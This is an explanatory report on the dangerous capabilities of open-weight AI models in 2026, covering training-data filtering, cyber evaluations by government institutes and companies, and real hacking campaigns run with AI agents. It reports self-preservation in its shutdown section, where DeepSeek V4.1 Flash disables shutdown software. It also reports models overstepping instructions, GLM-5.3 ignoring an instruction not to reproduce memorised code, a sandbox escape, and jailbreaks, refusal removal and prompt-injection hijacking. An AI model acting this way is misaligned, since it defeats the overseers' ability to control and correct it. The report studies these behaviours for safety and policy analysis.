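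Claims about tamper resistance are hard to compare because researchers choose their own attacks and measurements. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, and offers a common set of tests, applying nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. Even a shared test can only show that a model resists the attacks it includes. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing safeguards too burdensome.

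### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. Much of the specialised knowledge about dangerous viruses fits this description. Few customers need it, and a model can write software or summarise contracts well without it.

Filtering training data works badly for general behaviours such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist tampering better than models trained on unfiltered data. Insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a model may need examples of abuse to recognise and avoid it.

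Cyberattacks are a difficult intermediate case for filtering because some of the knowledge is specialised, such as collections of known attack techniques, but much of the skill is ordinary programming. A programmer who fixes a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, so a filter that removed everything useful to an attacker would also damage the coding ability people choose these models for. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive skills.

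An agent can also learn while it works by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. This makes missing knowledge less of an obstacle in hacking than in biology, where a person needs materials and a laboratory to find out whether instructions work.

Filtering can fail even in biology. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and colleagues in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and add that removing narrow scientific topics has worked less well than removing whole fields. They can't tell exactly why the results differ, partly because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists practical problems, including high costs, misclassified documents and lower data quality.

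### What Moonshot and Tencent removed

In autumn 2026 Moonshot and Tencent tried the difficult case on models meant for publication. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but had kept general programming. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

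The filtered version failed 19 per cent of the time, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5 per cent, but it kept about nine-tenths of that version's score and still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a much weaker aim than making the model harmless, because it allows open-weight models to keep getting better at hacking as long as some other model is better still.

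Moonshot also intervened later in training than *Deep Ignorance* did. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining, and from reinforcement learning. If Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3's weights, as seems likely, the model may still contain whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining. Fine-tuning could then quickly restore some of the lost performance, a possibility that Moonshot's two scores don't test.

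Tencent described a stricter selection of training data for Hy4, which it launched on 4 November. It limited cybersecurity training to defensive work such as finding and fixing software flaws. It left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses, according to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. A shorter Reuters report with the same title also lists reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code, among the excluded topics.

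Defenders use some of these skills too. Companies pay specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and Hugging Face needed reverse engineering to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. If Tencent's filter worked as intended, Hy4 would have been less useful for that investigation.

No independent test has confirmed either reduction. The Indian Express noted that nobody outside Moonshot had verified its results. Researchers can now test the published K3.1 Pro, but they can't check the size of the reduction without the unfiltered version, which Moonshot hasn't released. Tencent's own security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software. At launch, Tencent promised to publish the model's weights later with a report on its safety tests. Sunil and Baptista give no scores for Hy4, with or without the filter.

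Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't perfect. Infobae reported that the South China Morning Post doubted the reductions would last once anyone with enough equipment could modify the models. Moonshot could partly address that doubt by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on the removed material and publishing how much text it took to restore the score to 90.5 per cent.

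Even a durable filter protects only the model that has it. An attacker can choose a different open-weight model, such as Kimi K3. Filtering K3.1 Pro therefore matters mainly for attacks that older and unfiltered models can't carry out.

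## What tests find about dangerous capabilities in open models

The effect of Moonshot's and Tencent's filters depends on what the models already published can do. Government institutes and private companies have tested several of these models, mostly on cyberattacks. The results depend on whether they tested a model as its developer offers it or as an attacker would use it.

### How to test a model that anyone can alter

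A test of a closed model can leave the developer's filters on, because customers can't switch them off. An attacker's copy of an open-weight model has no such filters, so a realistic test must do without them too. Refusals trained into the weights also distort the result. If a model refuses a share r of the tasks and solves a share p of those it attempts, its measured success rate is

(1 − r) × p

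A model that refuses half the attacks in a test and succeeds at 40 per cent of the rest scores 20 per cent. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded copy gets a model that succeeds at close to 40 per cent.

Even 40 per cent may be too low, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on attack tasks, give it better tools or let it try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time therefore has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A low average success rate understates the risk, at least when failed attempts take few resources and don't alert the target.

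A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Succeeding at a task is therefore stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failing is that it lacks one, unless the model saw the answer in training.

OpenAI ran a much more demanding test in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as a programming agent on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

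The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. The altered model was perhaps slightly better at biology than the open-weight models available at the time. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The results are now out of date, because gpt-oss and o3 are far behind the models of late 2026, but the method is still the best example of a worst-case test.

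Government testers have done less. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, downloads open weights and runs them on its own servers without added filters. But its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) left the model's refusal training in place and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

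### The British tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of how far open models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography, reverse engineering and exploiting flaws in websites. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's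 GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. This range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times with a limit of 100 million tokens per run and counted the steps it completed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

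AISI's estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On the range, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyberattacks. So V4 Pro's lag on this test must be at least seven months.

AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. Both kinds of test suggest the lag has shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI's internal tests found for models released between January and September 2025.

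The low cost of open models makes repeated attempts more practical. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repetition would not help if the model always failed at the same step.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, because it tested only cyberattacks. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 supports this caution. It also found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The lag in biology could be shorter or longer than either. AISI's result also doesn't show whether open models will soon match the large gains in cyberattacks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview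 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

AISI didn't fine-tune either model or look for special ways to improve its performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated both. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but refusals had little effect because AISI got past them by asking again.

### GLM-5.3 and the ability to build exploits

CAISI judged Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks to date and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

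Anthropic used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, to compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from general release because of its hacking abilities. The test gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites, along with the patch for each. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, ideally one that runs any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

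Those rates are 12.2 and 13.7 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 percentage points, so the 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because repeated attempts at the same flaw are not independent. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so a match between the two models fits CAISI's estimate of about four months.

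In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 per cent of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had not managed any of them. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit, which took eight hours, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. A person with the right knowledge chose the target and guided that work.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, concludes that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. Simple techniques got past its refusals in most of Anthropic's simulated tests. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers also made a version with weaker refusals that could still do most normal tasks. This suggests that an attacker can remove GLM-5.3's refusals without making the model much less capable.

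Anthropic sells competing models and restricts its own most capable ones, so it benefits from showing that a rival's open release is dangerous. CAISI's assessment came out twelve days earlier and supports Anthropic's claim about the model's capability, but CAISI is part of the American government, which isn't a neutral judge of Chinese companies either.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios that drew on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. It moved between machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios.

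GLM-5.3 was a large improvement on GLM-5.2 here too. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the older model did better on short technical tasks than on multi-stage scenarios or open-ended research into real software. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The added danger depends on which tasks the model can newly complete, so a doubled test score doesn't mean twice the danger.

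Irregular also found one reason tests can overstate ability. In a separate exercise, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had apparently memorised much of the original code in training and could compare the altered version with the original. Memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, although in some it only supported a finding the model had already made. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw would not have this help, because there is no correct version to compare with.

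Cutting off the internet doesn't solve this problem, because the code is already in the weights. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached the right answers. A score based only on correct answers would miss both the memorisation and the fact that the model broke the instruction. The finding comes from the planted flaws, so it doesn't necessarily cast doubt on the three completed attack scenarios.

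### CAISI's tests of Kimi and DeepSeek

CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, about a month before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. In their joint preliminary assessment, K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The score measures how many of 16 types of progress towards an attack a model makes across the benchmark's 41 tasks. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, in any task, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

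In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the model had scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench. Results can therefore differ by almost three points even between tests by the same institute, which makes small gaps between models hard to interpret.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, the best in six or seven runs out of ten. K3's success rate is uncertain because it had only ten runs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

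The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. This conclusion does not extend to well-defended companies, because the test range has no human defenders or defensive software, models are not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to the goal. The institutes also ran only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone.

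CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covered nine benchmarks in five subjects. To combine them, CAISI assumes that a model solves a task with probability

sigmoid(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. This is a simpler version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, since it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI converts θ to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

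V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. V4 Pro came within six points of GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, but scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in other languages. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it is harder to argue that it picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

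The eight-month lag is a poor measure of V4 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because only one of the nine benchmarks tested that ability, and CAISI estimated the model's 32 per cent score on it from a subset of the tasks. On AISI's 70 narrow cyber tasks, V4 Pro was five months behind.

Older CAISI evaluations are now mainly useful as history. In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of R1 against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. V3.1 solved 40 per cent of the hacking challenges in Cybench and GPT-5 solved 74 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. In November, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than V3.1 and behind the leading American models.

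### What a refusal test measures

The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in capability and refused none of the offensive cyber or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A weak model can agree to a task and then fail at it, so a lack of refusals doesn't show that a model is capable of causing harm.

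CAISI's results qualify the second finding. CAISI sent 30 single requests for help with clearly malicious cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. The model still refused most when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and its answers often contained less useful detail than they did without the jailbreak. But on ten ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused to work on an exploit, even over as many as 300 messages.

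The wording and form of the request probably explain the difference. Security specialists also build exploits, and ExploitBench tasks don't mention a criminal purpose. A malicious user can leave out the purpose too, so a model's response to overtly criminal requests is a poor measure of how much it would help a careful attacker. SaferAI may have got no refusals because its tasks were more like CAISI's exploit-building tasks than CAISI's openly malicious questions.

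In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result can't show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a biological weapon. GLM-5.2 also scored 91 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, close to the best closed models, which shows broad scientific knowledge but not skill at guiding laboratory work.

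CAISI tested the American models' refusals with their developers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 had no filters, so the comparison doesn't show whether American developers are better at training refusals into the weights.

Refusals in Chinese open models have nevertheless improved. In September 2025, CAISI found that a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's model to comply with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Chinese open models have also become more resistant to hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. TechRepublic reports that R1 tried to send out security codes in 37 per cent of such tests in 2025. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, although an automated search for new attacks was more successful.

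These improvements help people who use the models honestly. For example, a hospital running an agent on GLM-5.2 benefits if the agent doesn't follow hidden instructions. A refusal may also lead someone who makes a casual malicious request to give up, but the improvements offer little protection against an attacker who controls the weights.

### How DeepSeek's model responds to a shutdown warning

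A model can also do harm its user never asked for. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company, published 34 evaluations of whether an agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several, including a blackmail scenario, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

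In one evaluation, the model learned while working on a task that it was about to be shut down. When it received only this warning, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, this fell to 2 per cent. The instruction prevented most of the failures, but the person running the agent must think to give it, and even 2 per cent is a lot for a company that runs thousands of agents.

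Instructions didn't always work, either. During a long task, V4.1 Flash stopped another agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere with it. Fangcun's researchers attribute such behaviour to the model's drive to finish its work. A model rewarded in training for completing tasks could learn to remove whatever stops it, so the test results can be explained without deliberate resistance to human control, which would be more alarming.

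Fangcun says the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, the 39 per cent figure is too low. But artificial scenarios can also provoke behaviour that would seldom occur in real work, so the figure could be too high or too low.

The tests ran through DeepSeek's public service from 4 to 25 October. The version Fangcun names came out on 17 October, so the earlier tests presumably covered older versions. The results show how the model behaves for DeepSeek's customers, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy could make it behave better or worse. Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek.

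Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the assessment was meant to show problems common to large models, not ones specific to DeepSeek. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that V4.1 Flash matched or came close to leading closed models in several areas. Other Chinese models have similar problems. By September, Reuters had found at least 20 studies in which agents using them deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of one of AISI's test environments but didn't try to break into other companies' websites.

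### Where the results agree

The table lists the main evaluations, newest first.

| Evaluator and date | Open-weight model | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fangcun AI, October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning, 2% when told to allow shutdown | The model often seemed to recognise tests |
| Irregular, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios and refused none | Simulated networks |
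| Anthropic, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 50 exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview | The tester is a competitor |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About four months behind on cyberattacks | Covers only cyberattacks |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Few tests and no active defenders |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Four to seven months behind on cyberattacks | No fine-tuning |
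| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 on cyberattacks | Refusal training left in place |
| SaferAI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Refused no offensive cyber or biology task | Compliance doesn't prove skill |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind overall | Only one of nine benchmarks tested cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned for harm | Weaker than o3 | Both models are now old |

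The best-supported finding is that the strongest open-weight models trail the best closed ones at cyberattacks by about four to seven months. AISI and CAISI reached similar estimates for GLM-5.2 using largely different tasks, and CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3 is at the short end of this range. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 was also well behind Astra. The evaluations aren't fully independent, because CAISI, AISI and Anthropic all used ExploitBench. That test covers only one part of one browser, and a weakness in it would affect all three evaluations.

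Refusals also hardly hindered technical attack work across the evaluations. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all attempted to build exploits or attack simulated networks when testers asked them to, even with their refusal training intact.

Evidence about biology is much weaker. SaferAI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive questions, but neither showed that its answers would help someone carry out an attack. The results on shutdown come from one company's tests of one model and need repeating.

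The estimated lag in cyberattack ability may also overstate how far behind a determined attacker using an open model would be. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability and left the refusal training in both kinds of model, so the comparison is fairly even. But outsiders can freely fine-tune only the open models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training it to attack, but none of the government evaluations in the table included such training for a 2026 model. None of the evaluations covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the strongest open-weight model.

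## Recorded harm, defensive use and the added risk of openness

Hackers already use open-weight models in real attacks. In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese espionage group had used DeepSeek against organisations in at least 14 countries. The group had been targeting governments since 2021 and might have attacked many of the same organisations anyway, so the report doesn't by itself show that publishing DeepSeek's weights did harm. Judging a release requires knowing its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible.

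### Six steps for assessing added risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues adapted a method from computer security to assess marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning the harm such attackers do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
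4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The marginal risk is M = H₁ − H₀, where H₁ is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights and H₀ is the expected harm if it doesn't. M depends heavily on what H₀ includes. Suppose hackers would do 100 units of damage without AI, 130 with closed models, and 140 once an open model is also available. M is then 40 if the baseline is a world without AI, but only 10 if the baseline already includes closed models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe when using it as the baseline.

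Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked. In their own preliminary analysis, open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers have long had other tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. They also knew of no malicious user who had successfully used an open model for this purpose.

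They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software could already produce such images, but anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could easily use the result. Some of these models ran on a phone, and there were already victims. A claim that open weights are safe or dangerous therefore means little unless it specifies the threat.

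The low estimate for hacking dates from February 2024, before AI agents could carry out long attacks. CrowdStrike's case provides more recent evidence for checking that estimate.

### The Vapor Panda campaign

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes the attacks to a group it calls Vapor Panda. The group used ARTEX, a program that turns a language model into a team of hacking agents. ARTEX gives the model a command line, a shared record of what the agents have found and a planner that divides the work, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

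The attacks began on 17 October. Over 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American chip and defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations, where they installed a program that let them return.

Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) reports a much larger figure from CrowdStrike, which said that about 70 per cent of the targets, or roughly 140, had been compromised. That figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence, so nine is the safer minimum. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) points out that neither the company's report nor the first press coverage cited confirmation from a government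 or a victim.

A human operator stayed in charge, giving the agents instructions in Chinese, such as to extract administrators' passwords, and supplying material they couldn't have worked out. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator provided a 2022 copy of a mail-server directory that contained authentication keys. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's mail. It then found settings for the internal network in a user's sent messages and got in with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak.

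Sources disagree on whether hackers have yet carried out an attack without a human in charge. A Google analyst told iTnews there was no evidence of fully autonomous hacking, but the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure attributes a September attack on its network to an agent acting autonomously with ARTEX.

### What DeepSeek contributed

The model's main contribution was speed. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, told Kapko that a human attacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. An agent may waste many of its commands, however. Meyers also said the attacks contained nothing new except their speed and scale. CrowdStrike thinks ARTEX lets a small team pursue more targets without changing the team's basic mission, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide*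 (2026).

Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a smaller campaign, investigated by Kaspersky, in which Chinese-speaking hackers attacked educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. In one attack, they broke in by hand and spent about a day exploring the system. They returned two weeks later with an AI agent, which secured lasting access and surveyed the machine within two minutes, then mapped the wider network in about five hours. The two phases involved different tasks, so the times don't show exactly how much the agent sped up the attack.

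DeepSeek's low price also made it practical to attack so many targets. In a single intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rates in AISI's tests on a simulated company network, that intrusion would have cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus. Two hundred equally demanding intrusions would have cost about $3,300 and $240,000. These figures are rough because the hackers may have used a different DeepSeek model or a different mix of input and output tokens. A state-backed group could afford either sum, but a small criminal gang might be able to afford only the lower one.

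Without DeepSeek, Vapor Panda could have kept working by hand and attacked fewer organisations, or it could have used another model. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and an attacker had already used ARTEX and Claude agents against South Korean banks. A closed model would have carried a greater risk of refusals and account bans. Another open-weight model would have avoided the bans, and GLM-5.2 had done better than V4 Pro in AISI's simulated company network.

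It is unclear from press coverage whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, rented them from a cloud company or used DeepSeek's own service. CrowdStrike's summary refers to DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM", which weakly suggests that the group paid for access to both. If it used DeepSeek's service, DeepSeek could have seen the requests and closed the account. The attack would then be evidence of weak monitoring and cheap access, both of which are also possible with a closed model.

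TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, says Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful, cheap to run and easy to customise, and has few safeguards against hacking. Of these advantages, only easy customisation clearly depends on published weights. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which its researchers think is too expensive for hackers to run. The most capable open-weight model is therefore not necessarily the one hackers misuse most.

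Most of the defences CrowdStrike recommends would also stop a human attacker. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists these defences: changing keys after any suspected leak, updating internet-connected machines, limiting what cloud accounts can do and installing intrusion-detection software. New keys would have blocked the first step of the Greek attack. But defenders have less time to react when an agent tries several routes at once. Microsoft found that another Chinese group using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access to a cloud system in under three hours.

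The campaign shows that AI agents add considerable risk compared with hacking by hand. DeepSeek contributed less to that risk, because the group had other models to choose from. Nobody has measured how much the published weights mattered.

Comparing each new open model only with the last one can hide accumulated risk. If each model is 5 per cent more useful to attackers than its predecessor, every release looks almost harmless, but after ten releases attackers have a model 63 per cent more useful than the one they started with (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Comparing each release with a fixed starting point as well would reveal this increase.

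### Why counts of misuse are biased

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that had used Claude. The company could see the activity on its own servers and ban the accounts.

CrowdStrike had to discover Vapor Panda's campaign from outside. Its threat hunters noticed the attacks and traced them to a server running ARTEX. The server intermittently exposed the hackers' tools, target lists and transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts included the operator's instructions, timestamped in China Standard Time. If the hackers had secured the server, CrowdStrike might still have detected the break-ins, but it would have known much less about the AI behind them.

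Outsiders find misuse of closed models through similar mistakes. The security company CyCraft traced an attack on a Western think tank to a company that sells hacking software. Thousands of that company's screenshots were on a public drive, and some showed its staff using ChatGPT to help build a program for decrypting stolen Signal messages. The developer of a closed model can also detect misuse, but when someone runs a downloaded model privately, only an outsider can.

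If the developer detects a share *a* of attacks and outsiders independently detect a share *b*, the share detected by at least one of them is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose hackers carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with downloaded ones. Developers can monitor only the closed models and detect half of those attacks, while outsiders detect a fifth of all attacks. The public record could then contain 60 attacks with closed models but only 20 with downloaded ones. Closed models would look three times as dangerous, although hackers had used both equally often.

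Other biases can work in the opposite direction. A closed developer may not disclose misuse it discovers, while a security company has a commercial reason to publicise a dramatic attack. Researchers can also name the wrong model. TeamT5 said it couldn't always identify which model hackers had used, and it could say only that the one used in an attack on a Taiwanese company's email system was probably DeepSeek's. Because investigators often rely on exposed servers, careful hackers are probably under-represented whichever model they use.

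Some attacks don't fit either category. In June 2026 researchers at Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong with logs from attacks on governments and financial companies, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with DeepSeek V4 Pro to rework exploits and create fake login pages. Counting this as one case for each model would exaggerate the number of attacks, but counting it under only one would hide the other's role. A month later, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another Chinese-speaking attacker had used DeepSeek against Asian organisations.

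Growth in the count is also hard to interpret. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in the first 30 days of October. Hackers may well have adopted agents that quickly, but CrowdStrike may also have become better at recognising them. The totals don't separate attacks that used open models from those that used closed ones.

Bans work to some extent, since a hacker who loses a Claude account loses time and perhaps a tested method. But Anthropic's ban records can't show how often hackers then continue with a downloaded model, because that model doesn't run on Anthropic's servers.

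### Open models in defence and research

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. CBS News reported that when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Claude Fable, misclassified the company's work as an attack, so it used open-weight models instead.

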